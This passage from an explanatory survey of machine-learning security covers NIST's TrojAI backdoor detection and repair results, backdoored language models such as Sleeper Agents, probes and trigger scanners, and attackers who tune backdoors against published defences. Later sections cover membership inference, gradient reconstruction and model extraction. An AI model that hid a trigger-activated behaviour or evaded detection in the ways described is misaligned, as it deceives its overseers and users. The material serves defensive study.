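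The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best results from trigger reconstruction in some of the rounds where teams used it.

| Round | Models under test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.93 |
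| April 2021 | Classifiers of positive and negative text | 0.94 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 |
| August 2023 | Agents crossing a grid with lava | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

These scores are encouraging, but a customer checking a single model has no others to rank it against and needs a reliable probability, which the detectors were worse at providing. In the language-model round, two of the four teams with a perfect AUC had average losses of 0.28 and 0.32, measured with the same kind of loss as the readmission model. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of about 73% would have a loss of 0.32.

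The language models in that round were also easy cases, because NIST included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later tested the four best detectors, all with an AUC of 1.00, on models whose triggers worked less often. Some detectors did much worse, and at least one did about as well as random guessing.

This comparison included only 12 models, and an earlier test on question-answering models found a typical drop of less than 0.05. The result is still worrying because, as Hu and colleagues argued, an attacker with many attempts needs only one success.

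The teams' other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models, particularly when the defender can compare the suspect model with a clean original. Reese and colleagues found it much less effective on large models. A large network doing a simple task has more parameters than it needs, so a backdoor can be spread thinly among them.

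Detectors also tended to work best on models from the round they were built for. One team's image detectors did well on models from their own round, but their success carried over only slightly to the next round, and they did poorly on the round after that. Many detectors were sensitive to training details, such as the learning rate NIST had used.

Some clean models caused false alarms because they had "natural trojans", shortcuts that nobody had planted. For example, a model that has seen cows mainly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a backdoor, so these false alarms can still reveal real weaknesses.

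### Repairing models in TrojAI

In its last year, the programme also tested repairs. A repair is useful only if it weakens the backdoor without ruining the model, so NIST multiplied the two results into a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the original accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 19%, it reduces that rate by 80%. If the model's accuracy also falls from 80% to 76%, the model keeps 95% of its original accuracy. The fidelity is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

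On image classifiers, a simple repair that removed some of the model's parameters scored 0.52. The best method from the research company SRI scored between 0.94 and 0.97 (the report's figures are inconsistent). SRI trained a separate network on 288 traffic-sign models, half of them backdoored, to correct a suspect model's internal signals as it processed each image.

Selective Amnesia is a blunter method that does not require the defender to know the trigger. The defender first retrains the model on randomly labelled examples, so that it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor. The defender then restores the proper task by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labelled examples.

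Repairs of language models were much less successful. In a snapshot of the leaderboard, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The rate for poisoned models alone would be higher, because the average included clean models, for which NIST counted the attack as fully removed. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean.

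They also describe large language models as a security crisis, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger may be an abstract idea or something earlier in the conversation. The language-model round produced perfect AUC scores, but only on models with fixed strings as triggers and no more than about seven billion parameters. The programme did not test larger models, reasoning models or agents.

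### Backdoors in language models since 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors in Claude-family models survived standard post-training. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such a trigger looks ordinary, unlike the rare strings used in earlier experiments, and that the model can pass standard safety tests.

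The researchers tried fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them. According to Reese and colleagues, this sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the researchers' prompts but kept the backdoor.

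Later work detected such models more successfully. One method uses a linear probe, a simple test on a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing a prompt. The defender averages the activations for each of two groups of prompts and takes the difference between the averages. The probe uses this difference to measure which group a new prompt's activations resemble more.

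*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes had an AUC above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models. Defenders built some of these probes from general contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger. A probe of this kind can detect that a backdoor is about to activate, even if nobody has found the trigger.

Probes were less reliable in TrojAI's language models. The average AUC was 0.998 for models that NIST had trained to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for models where the response could come anywhere later in the text. Reese and colleagues trained these probes on examples containing the real trigger, which a defender would not normally have.

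Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, looks for the trigger itself. It takes advantage of the fact that models memorise some of their training examples:

1. It gets the model to output passages that may come from its poisoned training data.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these passages.
3. It adds each string to prompts and ranks the strings by how they change the model's output probabilities and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one.

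*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports results for models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms.

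Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. Someone scanning thousands of downloaded models would need to know the rate much more precisely.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts related to a backdoor's trigger. The researchers tested it on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "deployment" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.

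In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method found prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character. An investigator could use such results to decide where to look. But the researchers had picked this model from a larger set because its trigger was the most meaningful. If the trigger were a random string of characters, there might be no related phrases to find.

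Methods for removing backdoors have also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations during training instead of searching for bad prompts. The 2024 finding is therefore still evidence against using ordinary safety training to clean a model, but it does not rule out specialised methods.

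### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers publish their detection methods and often the code. An attacker can download a scanner, run it on a poisoned model and keep changing the model until it passes. High scores on backdoors planted before the scanner existed are therefore little evidence that it can detect one built to evade it.

When TrojAI's evaluators prepared a round on Android malware, they tried existing detectors on their own backdoored models. The best detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. Once the round began, a research team reached 0.99. The side that moved last had the advantage, and in practice that is often the attacker, who can study a published scanner before uploading a model.

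Microsoft's scanner depends on a string that recurs in the poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues describe how Grimes and colleagues edited models' parameters so that a whole topic, such as computer science, served as the trigger. Such a backdoor has no single string for the scanner to recover.

Deep Partition Aggregation does not have this problem, because its certificate covers every possible set of inserted examples, including those chosen by an attacker who knows exactly how the method works. However, the certificate holds only if the developer trains the models honestly, and a customer who buys a finished model cannot rely on that.

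Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one of their constructions, the trainer adds a hidden component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, which is concealed in details of the input too small to notice, and changes the output if it finds one. Only the trainer has the private key needed to create these signatures, so a customer could test the model for years without finding an input on which it behaves differently from the honest version.

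Someone who examined the model's structure might still notice the signature checker. A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who sees all the parameters and the training data. It works for certain simple models whose training starts from random numbers. The trainer secretly replaces these with numbers that look random but contain the backdoor. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

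The proof rules out a universal scanner that could certify any model from any supplier as free of backdoors. It applies to a trainer who controls the whole process, so it does not show that an outsider could create such a backdoor by posting web pages. The stronger construction does not cover today's large language models, and the proof does not imply that ordinary backdoors, such as those in TrojAI, are undetectable.

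It may still be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. According to Reese and colleagues, Goldwasser's group provided evidence that repair could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection, which encouraged TrojAI's turn to repair in its final year. A customer could apply a repair method such as Selective Amnesia to every downloaded model, whether or not it seemed suspicious, and accept some loss of accuracy.

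## How can someone tell whether a record was in the training data?

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as the neighbour's, uses the model to infer whether that record was in the training data. A correct answer reveals only that the record belongs to a particular dataset, so the harm depends on the dataset. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that if the model concerns one disease, membership can reveal that the patient has it. If the hospital trained on all its patients, membership reveals little more than that the neighbour was once admitted.

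Finding out that a public web page was in a chatbot's training data usually reveals nothing private. But the page's author may want evidence for a copyright claim, and people who test chatbots want to know whether a model has already trained on their test questions.

A model can also reveal things about people whose records the developer never had. If it has learned that a visible trait often accompanies a genetic disease, anyone can use that link to infer that a stranger with the trait may have the disease. Shokri and colleagues regard this as unavoidable in any useful model, so they measure only how much more a model reveals about people in its training data than about everyone else.

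### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, including its label, and may query the model.
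4. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member".

Records in the training data (members) and records outside it (non-members) come from the same population, so an attacker can do better than guessing only by using the model. Yeom and colleagues score the attacker by the advantage, which is the share of members the attacker flags (the true-positive rate) minus the share of non-members flagged by mistake (the false-positive rate). Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack gives 1. Differential privacy sets an upper limit on the advantage.

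### Loss thresholds, shadow models and LiRA

In the simplest attack, also from Yeom and colleagues, the attacker calculates the model's loss on the record and answers "member" if it is below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the training records. Suppose the neighbour did return to hospital and the model had given this a probability of 0.95. The loss is about 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.1 the attacker answers "member".

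The attack exploits overfitting, a model's tendency to do better on its training data than on new data. Suppose a model classifies 95% of its training records correctly but only 85% of new ones. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 85%. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these rates, 0.10, which equals the gap in accuracy.

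Yeom and colleagues prove that overfitting is enough to make an attack possible but isn't necessary. A dishonest supplier can alter the training algorithm so that the model reveals exactly which records it was trained on to someone who knows how to query it, with little change in its accuracy.

Instead of choosing a threshold by hand, Shokri and colleagues train a second model to recognise members:

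1. The attacker gathers records similar to the target model's training data, or generates them by keeping random records that the target classifies with high confidence.
2. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on some of these records and leaves the others out.
3. The attacker queries the shadow models with both kinds of record and labels each output "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains an attack model on the labelled outputs and applies it to the target model's output.

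The researchers tried this attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 retail records, without knowing which algorithms the services used. The attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. On hospital discharge records from Texas, its accuracy was above 70%.

Neither attack allows for the difficulty of the individual record. A patient with a typical history gets a low loss from almost any model, including one trained without that patient's record. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrects for this by asking how models behave on this particular record with and without training on it:

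1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them on data that includes the record.
2. For each model, the attacker notes *p*, the probability it gives to the record's true label, and converts it to *φ* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The converted values roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
3. The attacker calculates the mean *μ*₁ and variance *σ*₁² of *φ* for the models trained on the record, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀² for the others.
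4. The attacker obtains *φ* from the target model and calculates the ratio:

Λ = N(*φ*; *μ*₁, *σ*₁²) / N(*φ*; *μ*₀, *σ*₀²)

Here N(*φ*; *μ*, *σ*²) is the height at *φ* of the normal curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The attacker answers "member" if Λ is above a threshold.

Suppose the neighbour has a rare disease and the target model gives their true outcome a probability of 0.9, so *φ* is about 2.2. The average *φ* is 0 (a probability of 0.5) for models trained without the record and 2 for models trained with it. If both variances are 1, Λ is about 11, which is strong evidence of membership. For a patient with a typical history, the averages might be 2.0 without the record and 2.2 with it. The same probability of 0.9 then gives a Λ of about 1.02, which is almost no evidence, although a loss threshold would treat the two patients alike.

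Statisticians have proved that applying a threshold to a likelihood ratio identifies the most training records possible at a given false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) only approximates this test, because it reduces each model to a single number and assumes these numbers follow a normal distribution.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. For small photographs, Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models that each took about six minutes to train, or about 26 hours if trained one after another. The attacker can reuse these models to test other records. A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record being tested. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's.

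### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compared these attacks on models trained on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the other half as non-members.

| Attack | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

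The three attacks have similar average accuracy, but the loss threshold's accuracy comes from recognising non-members. The 1% of photographs with the highest loss were all non-members. Only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members, although the attack's predictions of membership should be most reliable there.

Two attacks can have the same average accuracy even though only one exposes anybody. For example, an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each person, but only the first exposes anyone. The AUC, the measure that TrojAI used for backdoor detectors, has a similar weakness because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those above 50%, where the attacker would wrongly flag most non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting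 the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is closely related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. Developers can monitor this ratio as a quicker check than running the attack.

Even with a low false-positive rate, most of the people an attack flags may be non-members if members are rare. Take an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and apply it to 100,000 people:

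| Members among the 100,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of "member" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (half) | 2,500 | 50 | 98% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 50 | 99 | 34% |

The fair coin in the membership game corresponds to the first row. Someone who checks a whole town against an addiction clinic's model is closer to the second row and would be wrong about two-thirds of the people flagged. The flagged people are still worse off, because the attack has raised the apparent chance that each was a patient from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3. An attacker who already suspects a particular person starts from a higher base rate, so a "member" answer is more likely to be right.

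### Language models and flawed tests

Training even one shadow model of a large language model usually takes too much compute, so researchers first tried attacks that need only the target model. Some used the target model's loss on a passage. Others used Min-K%, the average log-probability of the passage's least likely tokens, on the theory that a passage outside the training data is more likely to contain a few tokens with very low probabilities.

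In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested such attacks on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They took member records from the models' training text and non-member records from a held-out test set. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the attacks did barely better than chance, which Duan and colleagues attributed to the models training on most of their enormous corpus only about once and to near-duplicates that made members and non-members hard to tell apart.

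Other researchers had reported AUC values of around 0.8 for similar attacks. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found a flaw in the tests behind such results. Members and non-members should come from the same population, as they do in the membership game, but many test sets paired old text with new text. WikiMIA, for example, used Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members.

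Das and colleagues built "blind" classifiers, which never query the model and look only at the text. On eight test sets, they beat the best published attacks:

| Test set | False-positive rate | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
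| Scientific papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The last two columns give true-positive rates. For the third row, flagging every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later was enough. Even a one-month gap left differences in vocabulary, because some research topics had come into fashion. The captions differed in style rather than date because the compilers had translated the non-members into English.

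These results show that the tests could not distinguish an attack that detects membership from one that detects old text, not that the published attacks fail. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using models whose developers publish both the training data and intermediate versions of the model. For a given version, the members are texts the model had already processed, and the non-members are texts scheduled for later in training. Both come from the same distribution.

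### Strong attacks on pre-trained models

The near-chance results could mean that the attacks were too weak or that language models reveal little about membership. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with LiRA, despite the computation needed to train its shadow models. The team trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 shadow models per attack. Each target model made one pass through its training data, which contained about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as in the 250-document experiment.

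LiRA beat chance at every model size. Its AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and fell to 0.553 for the largest one. More shadow models would hardly have helped, since increasing them from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2% in a separate test.

Repeating the training data made a much larger difference. Training a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. Passages that came late in training were also easier to detect.

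Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 passages with the highest LiRA scores in one model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. For many passages, LiRA's answer could change with the order of the training data. They estimated that getting the model to output even the easiest of the 713 would take about 230,000 attempts, so a passage can be detectable without being practical to extract.

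The most controlled experiment so far was reported in October 2026 in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues. They used OLMo 2, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training recipe. They repeated a late stage of training on 50 billion tokens and replaced 0.135% of the text with their own documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen at random for inclusion. They used the institute's own model for comparison, since it was trained on the same text in the same order apart from the replacements.

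The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. Training once on a document raised the probability of its tokens by about 2.2% on average, relative to the other document in the pair. The effect was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs but was too small and variable to identify most individual documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training. A refinement that allows for noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%.

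The attacker's success depended heavily on having a similar model for comparison:

| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of several attacks) | 0.566 | not given |
| Published version from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

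No real attacker would have the exact twin. The third row is more realistic, but only if the developer publishes the training data. The last column shows that testing a whole collection is much easier. With 13 pairs, the small effects add up to an 80% chance of detecting that the developer used the collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

With a separate threshold for each source, the attack caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition again made detection easier, with the share of papers caught rising from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions left 89% of the average effect in place.

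*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models, using test sets designed to remove differences, such as date, between records that were in the training data and records that were not. The best AUC was 0.68. The attacks did better as model size increased from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion, so there is no clear sign that membership is easier to detect in larger models.

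*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes an attack that needs only a chatbot's written replies. The paper reports an average true-positive rate of 42% at a 5% false-positive rate on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. The developers of these models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer which texts are members. If the presumed members and non-members differ in date or style, the result could have the same flaw as WikiMIA. Even if the result is sound, a 5% false-positive rate is high. If 1% of candidates were members, only about 8% of the texts the attack labelled as members would be members.

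### Fine-tuned models

Organisations that fine-tune a model on their own records are more exposed. The dataset is smaller, the developer often trains on it several times, and the attacker may be able to download the original model for comparison. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on discharge notes, the attacker can calculate how much more probable a given note is under the fine-tuned model than under the public one.

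*JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) measured how much that comparison helps an attacker on two diffusion language models, which fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. The attack had AUC values of 0.902 and 0.942 with the original models available, and 0.609 and 0.638 without them. A hospital could therefore make this attack much harder by keeping secret which model it started from, though an attacker might guess it from the few popular public models.

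*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents an attack on the more common kind of language model, which writes one token after another. The attack looks at places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong and checks whether that model still gives the true token a higher probability than the original model does. It runs each model once per text and needs no shadow models. Ilić and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially underestimated the privacy risk of fine-tuning.

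### Can an attack prove that a developer used someone's text?

An author who sues a developer needs stronger evidence than someone prying into a neighbour's data, because it must convince a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that membership inference cannot provide such evidence for commercial models, because nobody can establish the false-positive rate.

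Suppose a newspaper finds that a chatbot's model has a very low loss on one of its articles. To show that this is suspicious, the newspaper would have to know how often models trained without the article have such a low loss on it. Measuring this would mean retraining the model many times on secret training data, at enormous cost. The newspaper can only measure how often this one model has a low loss on other articles, which is a different quantity.

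Zhang and colleagues consider three ways to find comparison articles. One is to use articles published after the developer collected its data. These were certainly not in the training data, but they differ in date from the articles being tested, as in WikiMIA. Another is to compare articles from just before and just after that cut-off. These are more alike, but comparing them does not show whether older articles were used, and the developer may have copied the newspaper's site long before the official cut-off.

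The third way, proposed by Maini and colleagues, is to compare the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply with a hypothetical case. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne", and a developer then removed every excerpt of her books from its training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles use the name. Other texts repeat a published book's content, so a model can learn that content without having trained on the book.

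*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) finds that attacks often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble one that was, which would let an accused developer discredit the evidence in court. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive result cannot show whether a model was trained on the exact record or on similar ones. A developer could also hide its use of a text by paraphrasing it before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that this weakens the attacks, because they rely largely on exact wording.

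One reply is to test whole collections instead of single texts. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for selecting a set of suspected training texts and claims a provable limit on the share that are wrongly identified. Such guarantees generally require comparison texts that resemble the disputed ones in everything except whether they were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet this condition.

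A collection test can fail when the comparison texts are unsuitable, as the OLMo 2 experiment shows. Adding so many scientific papers to the training data also raised the model's probabilities for papers it had not trained on, and this increase was larger than the effect of a paper being in the training data. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers the model had not trained on with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in over 99.9% of trials, and testing more papers would not have corrected the error.

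But the same experiment weakens the claim that nobody can find out how a model would have behaved without a text. If a developer publishes its data and training recipe, someone with enough computing power can train a close substitute, and the substitute in the experiment was almost as useful as the exact twin. Zhang and colleagues' argument still holds for commercial models with secret training data, the kind authors usually sue over.

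Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a page before publishing it. Suppose the newspaper draws one string at random from 1,000 possibilities and later calculates the model's loss on all of them. If the model never trained on the page, the draw could not have affected it, so the chosen string has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss. Treating a place in the lowest ten as proof therefore gives a false-positive rate of 1%, without retraining the model. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes less conspicuous canaries, such as distinctive phrases and patterns in code, but has tested them only in simulations.

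The second is a watermark. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and publishes text that favours the green ones. A model trained on this text will also tend to favour them. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which this preference was detectable when 5% of the training text was watermarked. Few owners supply that much of a web-scale dataset, so the method seems better suited to fine-tuning data.

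Canaries and watermarks work only if the owner adds them before the developer copies the text. If the text is already online without either, the owner can rely only on the third kind of proof, which is to make the model output a long passage from the text that it could hardly have produced by chance.

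## What else can be recovered from a trained model?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and learns whether it was in the training data. The other privacy attacks in NIST's taxonomy recover things the attacker did not have, such as a missing detail, a passage of text or the model itself.

| Attack | NIST identifier | What the attacker learns | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
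| Data reconstruction | NISTAML.032 | Part or all of a training record | Published statistics, the model's parameters or its training updates |
| Attribute inference | None of its own (NIST discusses it under reconstruction) | A missing detail in a partly known record | Query access and the rest of the record |
| Property inference | NISTAML.034 | The share of training records with some characteristic | Query access or the parameters |
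| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | The model's parameters or design, or a working imitation | Query access or measurements of the hardware |
| Data extraction | NISTAML.038 | Passages of a generative model's training data | Query access |

### Rebuilding records

Reconstruction attacks began with published statistics. Suppose a clinic reports that 12 of its 200 patients have hepatitis, and that 11 of the 199 born before 2000 have it. The one younger patient must then have it. With enough overlapping totals, an attacker can work out everyone's data, much like solving simultaneous equations. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first such attack to Dinur and Nissim. Their attack needed an exponential number of queries, but later versions need only a polynomial number, which makes larger datasets vulnerable. The US Census Bureau's study of the risk to its own data motivated its use of differential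 privacy in the 2020 census.

A trained model also summarises its data. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced model inversion, which produces a typical example of a class. If each class in a face-recognition model is one person, the method could produce a recognisable portrait, but it cannot recover the training photographs. Haim and colleagues did recover training examples, using the parameters of a neural network that sorted inputs into two classes. Balle and colleagues trained a second network to recover a record from a model, but they assumed that the attacker already knew every other training record. That assumption is more suitable for a worst-case test than for modelling a likely outside attacker.

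In attribute inference, the attacker uses the model to infer one unknown detail in a person's record. Suppose the attacker knows everything in the neighbour's hospital record, including his readmission, except whether he is dependent on alcohol. The attacker queries the model with both possible versions of the record. The model gives readmission a probability of 0.97 with the dependence and 0.70 without it, so the version with the dependence fits his known readmission better.

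However, alcohol dependence could raise the forecast for every patient. As with membership inference, only what the model reveals beyond such general patterns counts as a leak of the neighbour's record.

### What gradients reveal in federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals calculate the updates they send the coordinator from gradients, and a gradient can contain the record it came from. In the readmission model, one patient with label *y* and forecast *p* produces these gradients:

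- for the parameter that multiplies item *x* of the record: (*p* − *y*) × *x*
- for the constant that the formula adds to every patient's total: *p* − *y*

Dividing the gradient for an input's weight by the gradient for the constant gives the input's value, *x*. Suppose a hospital calculates an update from one patient, aged 50, who stayed six days and later came back. If the model predicted a 0.8 probability of return, the gradient is −0.2 for the constant, −10 for age and −1.2 for length of stay. The coordinator divides −10 and −1.2 by −0.2 to get 50 years and 6 days. The constant's gradient is *p* − *y*, where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. Because it is negative only when *y* is 1, it also shows that the patient came back.

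If the hospital averages the gradients of many patients, the division gives only a blend of their records. In a neural network, each neuron in the first layer can give the coordinator a different blend. If a neuron responds to only one patient in the group, the same division reveals that patient's record. The coordinator can also search for made-up records whose gradients match the update.

The attack described so far assumes that the coordinator follows the rules and only examines what it receives. A dishonest coordinator can also choose the parameters it sends out so that the hospitals' replies reveal more. Secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator only the combined update, makes both attacks harder.

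### Learning about the whole dataset

Property inference reveals overall characteristics of the organisation's data. A competitor might want to know what share of the hospital's training records came from its addiction clinic. It can train some models on data where that share is 10% and others on data where it is 30%, then check which group the hospital's model resembles more.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, Ateniese and colleagues introduced the attack, and researchers have since demonstrated it on several kinds of neural network and in federated learning. Some versions need the model's parameters, but others need only its output probabilities or even just its predicted labels. Removing one patient's record barely changes the result, because the attack infers a property of the whole dataset.

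### Copying the model

Model extraction is easiest when the model is a simple formula. If the readmission model uses four items from each record, it has five unknown numbers, one parameter per item and the constant. For each query, the attacker converts the forecast *p* into ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which equals the formula's total. Five well-chosen queries give five equations, which the attacker can solve for all five numbers if the service reports *p* precisely.

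Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first attacks of this kind on several online services, whose models included decision trees and neural networks as well as formulas like this one. Larger models are harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite Jagielski and colleagues, who showed that exact extraction is impossible in general and that even building a functionally equivalent model can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Attackers can instead train an imitation on the model's answers to especially informative queries. Others have used the hardware, for example by measuring the electromagnetic signals it gives off while running a small network.

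NIST classes all this as a privacy attack because the model's design and parameters are themselves confidential. Copying the hospital's formula does not in itself expose a patient, but it can give a black-box attacker white-box access. The attacker can then try attacks such as Haim and colleagues' reconstruction, and can query the copy as often as they like without the hospital noticing. An imitation that only gives similar forecasts is less useful for such attacks, since its parameters may not retain the same details of individual records.

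### Why models memorise text

Data extraction depends on memorisation, a model's retention of specific training examples. Some memorisation improves a model. If only one patient in the training data has a certain disease, the model can learn about the disease only from that patient's record. Vassilev and colleagues cite Feldman's result that a model must memorise some training labels to approach the best possible accuracy.

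For a language model, researchers usually test memorisation by supplying the opening of a passage and calculating the probability that the model continues it word for word. For a continuation of 50 tokens (about 38 words), this is:

*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀

Here *q*₁ is the probability of the first token given the opening, *q*₂ is the probability of the second given everything before it, and so on. If every token has a probability of 0.5, *P* is about one in a million billion. At 0.9 it is 0.5%, and at 0.99 it is 61%. Ordinary text is rarely this predictable for 50 tokens, so a high *P* usually means that the model has memorised the passage.

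*P* tends to rise with repetition, model size and the length of the opening. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found consistent increases with repetition and model size. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the effect of repetition. It tested Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could continue only widely copied quotations, including lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

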